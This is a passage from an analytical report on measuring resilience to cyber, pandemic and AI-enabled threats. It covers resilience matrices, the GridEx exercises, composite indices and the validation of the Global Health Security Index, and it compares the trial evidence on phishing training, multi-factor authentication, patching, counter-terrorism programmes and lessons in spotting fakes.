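Another approach is to assess, before anything goes wrong, what an organisation is able to do. In 2013 Igor Linkov and colleagues proposed a resilience matrix for this. Its columns are four stages of an event: plan and prepare, absorb, recover, and adapt. Its rows are four domains. The physical domain covers equipment, and the information domain covers data about that equipment. The cognitive domain covers how people use the equipment and data to make decisions, and the social domain covers how they organise and communicate. Each of the 16 cells is for assessing how the organisation achieves one stage in one domain. Linkov's team filled the cells with 49 metrics, according to *Security Metrics in Industrial Control Systems* (2015). *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) gives an example from the social row, which is making particular employees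 responsible for each asset.

Here is how a water company might fill in the cognitive row for an attack in which an AI agent moves quickly through its network and feeds false readings to the control room:

| Stage | What the company needs to know | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and prepare | Can someone on duty order the plant's isolation at 3 a.m.? | Share of night shifts with an authorised person present |
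| Absorb | Would operators notice that a reading was false? | Minutes until staff in a drill compare the screen with the gauge on the tank |
| Recover | How would they decide that a controller was safe to reconnect? | Share of controllers that staff can check against a clean copy |
| Adapt | Would they change their plans afterwards? | Days between an incident and a revised, rehearsed plan |

The physical row would cover manual valves, the information row would cover offline copies of settings, and the social row would cover whether the electricity company would answer a call. The matrix is most useful for finding the cells that a utility can't fill in. Many utilities could probably complete the physical row in an afternoon but would struggle with the cognitive one.

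It is less reliable as a score. A NATO workshop report, *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), explains that commanders or analysts set the weights by judgement, and their choice can change which system scores higher. If one utility scores 9, 3, 6 and 6 for the four stages and another scores 5, 6, 6 and 5, the first has the higher simple average, 6.0 to 5.5. Doubling the weight on absorbing an attack puts the second ahead, 5.6 to 5.4. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (2023) explores using the parameters of a mathematical model as the measurements instead. This relies less on judgement, but it needs data from attacks or experiments, which a small water company won't have.

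### Simulating the disaster first

A simulation can produce curves for events that have not happened. Modellers build a software copy of the network, generate many combinations of failures, and calculate the loss of service in each. The climate study of infrastructure networks averages these losses to describe a network's resilience to a given storm, and also examines how widely they vary.

Averaging losses across scenarios makes sense for storms, but it can mislead a company preparing for an attack. In the invented example below, a grid loses 50 point-hours in each of 99 out of 100 equally likely scenarios and 3,000 in the other, where two particular substations fail together. The company can afford one of two safeguards.

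| | Loss in each of 99 scenarios | Loss in the worst scenario | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50 | 3,000 | 79.5 |
| Faster repair crews | 25 | 3,000 | 54.75 |
| A spare transformer for one of the two substations | 50 | 1,000 | 59.5 |

Faster crews are the better thing to buy if the threat is weather. But an attacker who has studied the grid would attack the two substations every time, and in that case the spare transformer would save 2,000 point-hours and faster crews would save none.

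Simulations are also limited to the failures that modellers think of. The NATO workshop report adds that modelling a system's processes requires a thorough understanding of the system and a great deal of information. The report considers it more promising to study the system as a network, focusing on how its parts connect.

In a stress test, a regulator specifies one severe scenario and asks every firm how it would cope. In 2024 the European Central Bank told 109 banks to assume that an attacker had got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems, so it tested recovery, not prevention. All the banks answered a questionnaire, but only 28 had to carry out an actual recovery and prove that it had worked. Those 28 results are much stronger evidence, because a bank can describe its backups in a questionnaire without ever having tried to restore them.

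### GridEx

Exercises test people as well as machines. GridEx is the largest exercise for North America's electricity industry, and NERC's information-sharing centre has run it every two years since 2011. More than 370 organisations took part in the eighth, on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Senior officials held a separate discussion exercise the next day. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that some of the growth came from easier ways to take part. Higher participation shows that more utilities are practising, but it is a poor indicator of readiness.

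The scenario was a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state. The organisers write the core material, and planners at each utility adapt it into their own exercise (Texas RE, *GridEx Planning*, 2025). Neighbouring organisations take part at the same time, so they have to coordinate as they would in a real emergency.

In one part of the scenario, drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station. According to Utility Dive, participants found that government agencies gave differing guidance on which detection equipment utilities could legally use. US airspace rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so utilities generally wait until it has landed to deal with it, which NERC says is often too late. NERC's main recommendation on drones was that the US and Canadian governments work with the industry to identify technology that utilities can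 legally use. A software model of the grid would probably not have revealed this obstacle, because it was a legal one.

GridEx is better at finding such problems than at certifying that a utility is safe. In CyberScoop's *‘GridEx’ offers stiff security test for an industry that welcomes the challenge*, an account of the 2019 exercise, one organiser described it as "purposely designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations". But the version each utility plays may be easier. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes a smaller package from which utilities choose the simulated events that suit them, which is sensible for a town with a tiny staff. Taking part can also help a utility meet a requirement to test its incident response plan at least every 15 months, so a utility could meet the requirement while avoiding the event it would handle worst.

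Even when a utility passes an exercise honestly, the result is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adapts. If there are 1,000 ways to attack a utility and it would fail against 50 of them, it has a 60% chance of passing ten exercises chosen at random. An attacker who tries one method after another would need about 20 attempts, on average, to find one that works, and AI agents make it easy to try that many. GridEx participants also know the date months ahead and have the right people present, whereas real attackers choose when to attack.

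The same limits apply to other planned exercises, including Cyber Storm, a US government simulation of a national cyber emergency that had over 2,000 participants in March 2022 (CISA, *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report*, 2023). Organisers could get stronger evidence by letting the attackers respond to the defence. For instance, once the utility isolates its controllers, the attackers could switch to its radio links or phone its staff with false orders. Banks already undergo intelligence-led tests that work somewhat like this. A power company can't risk a blackout for a test, so the attackers would have to target a replica of its control network, and the value of the result would depend on how closely the replica matched the real network.

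## How is the resilience of a country measured?

Researchers who want to assess a whole country's resilience before a disaster usually build an index, which combines many measurements into one or a few scores. A power company can learn a lot from a simulated attack on a replica of its network, but no government could run such a test on every hospital, bank and waterworks in the country. Drawing a resilience curve for the country would mean waiting for a disaster to happen.

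### How to build an index

People who build an index first define what it should measure, such as a country's resilience to cyberattacks. Nobody can observe resilience directly, so they choose indicators of it, such as the share of organisations that install security fixes on time. They then collect the data, convert it to a common scale, decide how much weight to give each indicator, and combine the results.

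Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021) argue in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* that these steps all involve judgement, and that the judgements become harder to see as the results move up to decision-makers. Experts may disagree about what belongs in the definition. Two indicators may overlap, so that one strength counts twice. The weights often reflect the values of the people who built the index. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* reports that in the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' preparedness for epidemics, immunisation makes up 19.5% of the prevention score and the oversight of risky research 14.4%. No experiment could show that immunisation deserves 19.5% rather than 25%, so the decimal places suggest more precision than the weights have.

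### An index for AI-enabled threats

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapted this approach to AI. Developers test what their models can do, but the harm also depends on where people use them. A model that can break into weakly defended networks is more dangerous to a country that has a lot of them. The framework has three parts, shown here with some of its cyber indicators:

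| Part | What it covers | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on online services; number and severity of attacks |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering just after a shock | Teams that track and respond to incidents; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install fixes |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies and institutions that reduce harm from future shocks | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure; public understanding of AI |

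The parts overlap. A hospital with too few technicians is easier to attack and also slower to recover, so an index could count the same shortage twice. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. This definition would have separated the parts, but they decided it would be too difficult to measure.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that governments could use the results to find gaps, and that developers could adjust a model's safeguards to the preparedness of different countries. Safeguards adjusted this way could fail, because an attacker in a well-defended country can attack a poorly defended one. So far the framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks. They left out loss of control over AI because they thought it was not yet defined well enough to assess a society's resilience to it.

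### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. On vulnerability, 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of 19.53% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On coping capacity, Australia had a national response centre that works around the clock and 1.8 million software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the 19th-highest number in the world. They used the number of developers as a proxy for the country's supply of security professionals.

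Both numbers are hard to interpret. A business that monitors its network well will notice more incidents, so a high figure may partly reflect good detection. Most developers on GitHub are not security specialists, and a ranking by total number favours countries with large populations. Some of the evidence was even more subjective. For example, the entry on the country's plan for chemical and biological incidents includes a grade of B minus from Anthropic's Claude.

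The results for adaptive capacity seemed to contradict each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, puts Australia in the top tier, "role-modelling", of its Global Cybersecurity Index. But in 2024 only 15% of Australian government bodies followed the cyber security practices required of them.

Both can be true because they measure different things. The ITU asks mainly about a country's commitments, such as cybercrime laws, a national strategy, a response team, training programmes and agreements with other countries. A government can have all of these while its departments run old software. The top tier also contains 46 countries, so being in it says little about how they differ. Another index, from Estonia's e-Governance Academy, gives points only where there is public evidence, such as a law or an official website. That makes exaggeration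 harder, but a country still gets points for a law whether or not people obey it.

The 15% figure is closer to what an attacker would encounter, though it probably makes the departments look worse than they are. The Australian standard has eight measures, including prompt patching and regular backups, and a body must reach the required level on all eight. If each body had a 79% chance of meeting each measure, independently of the others, only about 15% (0.79⁸) would meet them all. A department that fails on one measure is much better protected than one that fails on eight, but both count equally as failures in the headline figure.

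Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score because they had nothing to compare one with. They had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were themselves rankings, which can show that a country is doing better than others but not that it is safe. Instead, they listed likely improvements, which a minister can act on more easily than a score. These included better security practice across government, larger medical stockpiles and screening of DNA orders.

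### Two countries, four rankings

An overall score would also have depended on choices that have nothing to do with how well Australia is defended. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, as it did for the two utilities scored on the resilience matrix, and so can changing the scale or the way the scores are combined. Here are two invented countries with one indicator for each part of the framework:

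| | Aldova | Berania |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: businesses that had a cyber incident | 13% | 28% |
| Coping: vital services that recovered within a day in a drill | 20% | 80% |
| Adaptive: government bodies that meet required practices | 70% | 50% |

The second and third rows can serve as scores out of 100 as they stand. The first has to be turned around, because fewer incidents are better. Suppose the best country in the world has 10% and the worst 40%. Then

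score = 100 × (40 − incident rate) ÷ (40 − 10)

which gives Aldova 90 and Berania 40. The builders can now combine the three scores in several reasonable ways:

| Method | Aldova | Berania |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Half the weight on coping, a quarter on each of the others | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the three scores and take the cube root) | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| Simple average, but scoring incidents on a scale from 0% to 100% | 59.0 | 67.3 |

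Aldova ranks above the other country only under the first method, although nothing in either country has changed. In a simple average, Aldova's low incident rate makes up for its very poor recovery. The geometric mean mostly prevents this, because one very low score lowers the whole result a lot. That seems right for a country where four out of five vital services would stay down for more than a day. The last method keeps equal weights but shrinks the gap between the countries' incident scores from 50 points to 15, so incidents have less effect on the result.

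An honest index builder would publish all four results and say that the ranking is unstable. If one country came first by every reasonable method, a minister could take the ranking more seriously, though it would still be no more reliable than its indicators.

### Did the pandemic index predict anything?

The Global Health Security Index is one of the few indices to have faced a real test, because Covid-19 emerged within months of its publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, with scores for 195 countries based on 140 questions. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. In February 2020 President Trump cited the ranking as evidence that the United States was ready for Covid-19.

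By June, Britain had reported 618 deaths per million people, while New Zealand, which had ranked far lower on the index, had reported four. Kaiser and colleagues ranked 178 countries by index score and by reported death rate, and only 20 countries had ranks within 20 places of each other. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a useful index should have produced a negative one. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, wanted future editions to include political leadership and experience of earlier epidemics.

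Defenders of the index reasonably objected that the death figures in these studies were not comparable between countries. Well-prepared countries test more people and record more of their deaths. They also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to the old. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems one at a time. In the reported figures, each 10% increase in index score was associated with a death rate about 3% higher after 300 days, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After correction for both uncounted deaths and age, each 10% increase was associated with a death rate about 10% lower.

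How well the index appeared to predict death rates also depended on when it was tested. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between index score and death rate in major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic it was 0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates.

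The most thorough defence came from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, because these do not depend on anyone diagnosing Covid-19. For each of 183 countries they calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American Covid-19 rate

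A country with 18,000 excess deaths where 10,000 were expected would have a ratio of 1.8, about the world average. Researchers found that, after allowing for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a 0.21 lower ratio.

But when they replaced the excess-death estimates from a university institute's model with those from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the link disappeared. They point out that those two models rely more on reported deaths, which would bring back the original bias. This explanation is reasonable, but the finding still depends on one model's estimates of uncounted deaths. Some of the co-authors also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. GHS Index (2023) stated that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower death rates than less prepared ones. That overstates the evidence, because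 the correlation of −0.39 means that index scores account for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates from the same institute in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* and reached the opposite conclusion. They separated the infection rate from the risk of death once infected, and adjusted for more differences between countries, including altitude, obesity and the season. Neither outcome was meaningfully linked to the index.

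The newest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the disagreement. It examined 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. The index may largely have measured how rich and well governed a country was. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real link harder to detect, so this result weakens the case for the index but does not refute it.

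The index's "risk environment" category, which covers conditions such as effective government, social inclusion and public confidence, held up better than the total. It was the only category that Ledesma and colleagues could still link to lower mortality with all three sources of data, and Jang and colleagues found it among the two most informative. The United States ranked first overall, but among 57 high-income countries it came only 30th in this category and 41st for its mortality ratio. The total concealed the country's weakness in this category, which is a strong argument for publishing the parts separately, as Gandhi and colleagues did.

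An index of resilience to AI is harder to validate because no comparable shock has occurred to test it against. Until one does, governments can use the index as a checklist of possible weaknesses, but they have no basis for treating a high score as a forecast that a country will cope well.

### Asking people

Some conditions that matter in a crisis, such as trust, can't be seen in a country's laws or equipment, so the practical way to measure them is to ask people. Bollyky and colleagues used survey answers on whether people trusted their government and whether they thought "most people can be trusted". Countries with more trust had lower infection rates. If trust was the cause, bringing every country up to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. That is far from certain, because trust is also higher where there is less inequality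 and corruption. Still, the answers to a few survey questions were more clearly linked to infections than the 140 questions on the preparedness index.

Surveys are much less reliable on whether people are prepared. In the Australian data, 70% of businesses said they took preventive measures against cyber threats. Comparing this with the government's 15% doesn't show which is better defended, because a firm could truthfully answer yes if it had installed one antivirus program, while the departments had to meet a defined standard.

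The choice of people to ask also matters. *Learning from the past* reports a worldwide survey of spine surgeons, whose accounts of preparedness for Covid-19 matched the index poorly. They reported that the United States had not been adequately prepared. Surgeons know whether their own hospital ran short of masks, which an index built from public documents may miss, but this one profession can't assess a country's laboratories or border controls.

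A government can learn more by checking some survey answers against what people actually do. Suppose 80% of 500 head teachers say they would ring back before obeying a telephone order to close the school. An actor then places such a call to 50 schools chosen at random, and only 20 (40%) ring back. With so few schools, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, but that is still well below 80%. The survey remains useful because it shows that most heads know the rule. Since many didn't follow it in the drill, another leaflet would probably achieve little, but more practice might help.

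### Scoring a company

Companies that sell AI agents also affect how resilient a country is. In August 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted Gandhi and colleagues' framework to measure this effect using 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, including how widely customers use the agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Four concern coping, including whether customers can stop an agent quickly and see a record of what it did. The other eight concern adaptation, such as outside testing and public reporting of incidents.

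For their trial on Microsoft, they searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 that fitted an indicator. The company wrote in most detail about measures that are also products or selling points, such as giving each agent a verified identity, testing its abilities and supplying security tools. They found much less on measures that could be expensive or embarrassing for the company, such as a duty to shut agents down in an emergency, compensation for people harmed by an agent, and detailed incident reports.

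Counting passages would have been misleading. The indicator with the most matches, 25, was for risk thresholds, the capability levels at which a developer promises to take extra care. Yet Microsoft promises only further review and mitigations for a model that reaches its "critical" level, and does not rule out releasing it. "Error remediation" had 15 matches, but the company generally used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not making amends to anyone. As with Australia's place in the ITU's top tier, a lot of policy on paper could coexist with a serious gap.

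Simons and colleagues stress that a measure missing from the documents may still exist inside the company, but they assume that undisclosed measures are less likely to be in place than disclosed ones. This assumption is plausible for measures that customers would pay for, but less so for security arrangements that a company might sensibly keep secret. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes an unusually large amount, and a more secretive company would be harder to assess. If governments began to reward high scores, the easiest way to raise a score would be to publish more documents.

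The method needs two further tests, both of which Simons and colleagues propose. Independent readers should score the same documents to see whether they agree. Researchers should then compare the scores with records of real incidents to see whether companies that score well have fewer or less serious failures. The second test will have the same problem that misled the early Covid-19 studies, because a company that reports its incidents honestly will appear to have more of them.

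## Which measures have been shown to work?

A company or country can score well without being safer, so someone has to check that the measures behind the score reduce harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, current efforts at AI resilience are "uneven and largely untested", and the right measures vary with a country's language, wealth and geography. That is still broadly true ten months later. Hugging Face's staff contained a break-in with the help of AI, and Braham kept its water flowing by hand, but nobody knows how either attack would have ended without those measures.

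To learn whether a measure works, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. The most reliable comparison is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the measure. Cyber defence and counter-terrorism have produced some useful comparisons, but mostly from before attackers had capable AI, so the results may not hold against attackers who can use AI to personalise an attack, repeat it with little effort and change it when it fails.

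### Phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an eight-month test of this practice in 2023 on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital group. The study randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. After clicking, employees in four of the groups saw different kinds of lesson, and those in the fifth saw only an error page.

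Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the untrained group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, as 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% for one about holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, as people who had finished it in the past month did no better than those who were overdue to repeat it.

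One reason is that employees spent little time on the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and gave up, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway.

Earlier results for phishing training were worse. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and offered training to half of them. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more simulated phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped a little, but an email warning of the consequences of failing another test worked just as well. Training may therefore help mainly by reminding people that phishing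 exists.

These trials measured clicks rather than break-ins, and the San Diego trial covered only one employer. Even so, they are the strongest evidence available on any measure in this section, and their results are discouraging. At the average click rates in San Diego, an attacker who writes to 20 employees and needs only one to click would succeed 95% of the time against untrained staff and 92% against trained staff, assuming each person decides independently. An attacker with AI could write each person the message most likely to fool them, and try again next month. Training would probably help even less against such an attacker, so a hospital would do better to make stolen passwords useless.

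### Multi-factor authentication

A second proof of identity does this remarkably well for a single account. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft between April and September 2022. Specialists examined a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many accounts attackers had taken over in total. They put the rate at 1.0071% without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% with it:

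reduction in risk = 1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071) = 99.2%

Nobody assigned the accounts at random, and organisations that turn on multi-factor authentication may be more careful in other ways. A second part of the study largely avoids this problem by examining 7,861 protected accounts where an attacker had entered the correct password. The second check stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, against just under 1% for Microsoft's app. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the service, but bias would have to be very large to explain an effect of this size.

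Targeted attacks succeed more often. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack but only 76% of targeted ones. As *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) points out, an attacker can still get in through phishing or by hijacking a session. For example, a fake login page can pass the victim's password and code to the real site within seconds. This used to take some effort, which protected people whose accounts weren't worth it. If AI agents can do the work, the 76% figure may become a better guide to how well ordinary accounts are protected than the 99% figure. Physical security keys should hold up better, because they check the website's address and won't respond to a fake page.

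The benefit of multi-factor authentication also looks much smaller for whole organisations. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 field studies, including one by the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh ranked 11 security measures by how much less often the firms using them made insurance claims, and multi-factor authentication came last.

Patchy coverage could explain part of this. An organisation with 1,000 accounts, all with the second check, would have about an 8% chance of losing at least one over the five months, based on Microsoft's estimated rates and assuming attacks on different accounts are independent. If 50 accounts lacked the check, the chance would be 44%, and higher still if the attacker looked for those 50 first, which an AI agent can easily do.

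### Patching and Cyber Essentials

The measures that performed best in the review were reducing what an attacker can reach from the internet and installing security fixes quickly. In Marsh's data, firms that "hardened" their systems, such as by switching off services they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. The insurer Coalition found that customers with at least one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim.

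None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and there are signs that some measures look more effective than they are because careful firms are more likely to adopt them. Marsh's figures rank staff training above multi-factor authentication, which is hard to reconcile with the San Diego trial and Microsoft's data. Another study found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help restore files, so the firms that had it presumably also had better backups.

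The review's authors are affiliated with Coalition, which supplied some of the evidence. But a firm's own technicians can carry out most of the top-ranked measures using free public advice, so the ranking does not look like a sales pitch. These measures should also work well against AI-enabled attacks, because an AI agent can try every opening and most of this autumn's attacks exploited neglected maintenance.

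Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that follow this kind of advice. It covers firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware, and security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. A few months later, speaking as minister for cyber security, Clark gave a figure of 92% in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme works.

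These figures alone can't show whether the certificate reduces claims. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 2% of years, with or without a certificate, and other firms in 10%. If only careful firms join and nearly all the rest are careless, certified firms will make about 80% fewer claims even if the certificate has no effect. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, about 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Pye Tait Consulting also warn that members may have been more security-minded before they joined. But 35% of the members they surveyed had joined mainly because government contracts required it, so not all members joined voluntarily.

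Supporters also cite a finding that the scheme's controls deal with 99% of flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. Researchers drew 200 known flaws at random and worked out which ones the controls would stop at four imaginary companies, assuming that the companies installed fixes on time. In practice, companies often don't install fixes on time, and attackers choose the flaws that suit them.

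The certificate probably does reduce ordinary break-ins, because its controls include those with the best record elsewhere, but the true effect could be well below 80%. The scheme is designed to stop common attacks, not advanced, targeted ones. Targeted attacks will become more common as AI makes them easier to carry out. One certified organisation, the family-court service Cafcass, credits the scheme with getting its security patches installed within 14 days. That is good practice by past standards, but slow if attackers need only one day.

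### Counter-terrorism programmes

There is much less evidence on which counter-terrorism measures work. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven contained even a moderately rigorous test of whether a programme worked. Its answer to whether such programmes work was "we don't know", even though American spending on homeland security outside the defence budget had risen from $9 billion to $32 billion in five years.

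The seven studies mostly tracked the number of attacks before and after a policy began. Little seemed to help apart from airport metal detectors, whose side effects are disputed. Neither harsher punishment for hijackers nor United Nations resolutions on their own had a clear effect. Military retaliation, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986, was followed by more attacks in the short run. A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, but the reviewers were right to insist that a policy can do harm as well as fail.

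*Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) has since mapped the evidence on police, courts and prisons. The search of nearly 70,000 records produced 67 eligible studies, 14 of them randomised trials, according to *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024). That is a real improvement on the earlier seven. However, most of the studies concern policing, and many measure outcomes such as how well an investigation went. Very few measure whether anyone became less likely to turn to violence.

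There is little good evidence about which counter-radicalisation measures work. One review considered 2,273 possible studies of police work to build ties with communities and found only one that met its standard. A second review, of partnerships between police and other agencies, found only the same study, which evaluated an American community programme and had promising but mixed results. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, a 2024 review, is the most relevant to Britain's Prevent programme because it covers support tailored to individuals. It found very little robust evidence on the tools and approaches involved. *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, a December 2025 review of programmes for young people outside the justice system, found one eligible evaluation, from an unnamed city in East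 Africa. Social workers' home visits there seemed to keep teenagers from joining violent groups, but the evaluator thought the result was probably specific to that city.

Valdebenito and Eisner (2025), in *Protocol*, set out a plan for a larger analysis that would combine studies of every kind of programme against violent radicalisation to find which work best. But more reviews can't make up for missing trials. A government that wants to steer chatbot users away from violence would be copying a method whose effect on people is still largely unknown. Physical barriers are safer to borrow. A metal detector works the same way whether or not the hijacker planned the attack with AI, although AI may help the hijacker pick another target.

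### Warnings and lessons in spotting fakes

None of the network defences in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* would stop a phone call that uses a cloned voice, as the review acknowledges, because the caller doesn't have to break into anything. Researchers have tested two ways of preparing people for such calls.

One measure is to warn people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, which psychologists call inoculation. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published experiments on short videos that explain tricks such as false choices and emotionally loaded language. In the largest experiment, which involved about 22,600 YouTube users, those who had seen a video as an advertisement were about 5% better at recognising the trick when asked a test question within a day. Google's Jigsaw unit helped run the study. The setting was realistic, but the test question didn't measure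 whether people would refuse to act on the trick, and later experiments found that the benefit fades unless people get reminders.

The evidence on countering extremist propaganda is similar. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, a 2020 review, covers 19 studies of messages that challenge the case for violence. Twelve of the studies were randomised trials, and many used students as subjects. According to Neyroud and colleagues' summary, inoculation reduced some risk factors, such as hostility to outsiders, while straightforward persuasion had no significant effect. The reviewers found little evidence that any of the messages changed people's intention to act violently.

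Warnings can also make people more distrustful in general. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with games that teach players about fake news. Players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling true from false.

The second approach is to train people to spot AI-made media. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues analysed 56 papers and found that people's accuracy averaged about 56%, when guessing would give 50%. Training and other aids raised it to about 65%. In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues gave volunteers five minutes of instruction on the flaws in computer-generated faces, such as odd hairlines and teeth. Ordinary volunteers then identified 51% of the fakes, compared with 31% for those without training. Teaching people to spot fake voices is harder. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues,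 529 listeners caught 73% of fake speech clips, and hearing examples first helped only slightly.

The gains from training people to spot AI fakes will probably not last, because the lessons cover mistakes that current software makes and later versions may not. Listeners in the speech experiment also knew that some clips were fake, and people outside an experiment get no such warning. Inoculation has a better chance of lasting because it teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as false choices, which are the same whoever writes them. But it may protect people less well against an AI system that talks to them for an hour because, unlike a headline, the system can keep changing its approach.

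### How the evidence compares

| Measure | Quality of evidence | Size of effect | Likely transfer to AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | High: large randomised trials | 1.7 points fewer clicks in the largest recent trial; none or worse in an earlier one | Poor: better messages outweigh it |
| Multi-factor authentication | Moderate: large field data from the seller, not randomised | About 99% less risk per account; 76% of targeted attacks stopped | Good, if it covers every account and resists fake login pages |
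| Fast patching and fewer openings | Moderate: several studies agree, none randomised | Large, but uncertain | Good, if fixes arrive faster than before |
| Cyber Essentials | Low: members chose to join | 80% to 92% fewer claims, probably overstated | Fair against common attacks, unknown against targeted ones |
| Airport metal detectors | Low to moderate: before-and-after studies | Clear fall in hijackings, unclear effect on all attacks | Good at the gate, but switching targets gets easier |
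| Individual support against radicalisation | Very low | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inoculation videos | Moderate: randomised trials, but of recognition | About 5% better recognition, fading with time | Uncertain |
| Lessons in spotting fakes | Low to moderate: mostly short laboratory tests | Roughly 10 to 20 points soon after the lesson | Poor: the fakes improve |
| Ringing back on a published number | None from trials | Unknown | Plausibly good: the quality of the fake doesn't matter |

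### Testing what nobody has tested

The gap in the last row is the easiest to fill. A government could test whether practice calls make head teachers more likely to ring back before obeying a telephoned order to close. It would recruit 300 schools, ten in each of 30 areas, and randomly assign whole areas, because neighbouring heads talk to each other. Schools in half of the areas would get a leaflet, and the others would get the leaflet and two practice calls.

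The number of schools depends on the effect the government hopes to find. If 60% of heads with only the leaflet would obey a forged order, and practice cuts that to 40%, about 95 schools in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Schools in one area tend to resemble each other, so the trial needs more. If 5% of the variation in heads' behaviour is between areas, the number has to grow by a factor of

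1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

which makes about 140 schools, so 150 in each group is enough. An effect as small as the one in San Diego would take more than 5,000 people in each group to detect with a single email.

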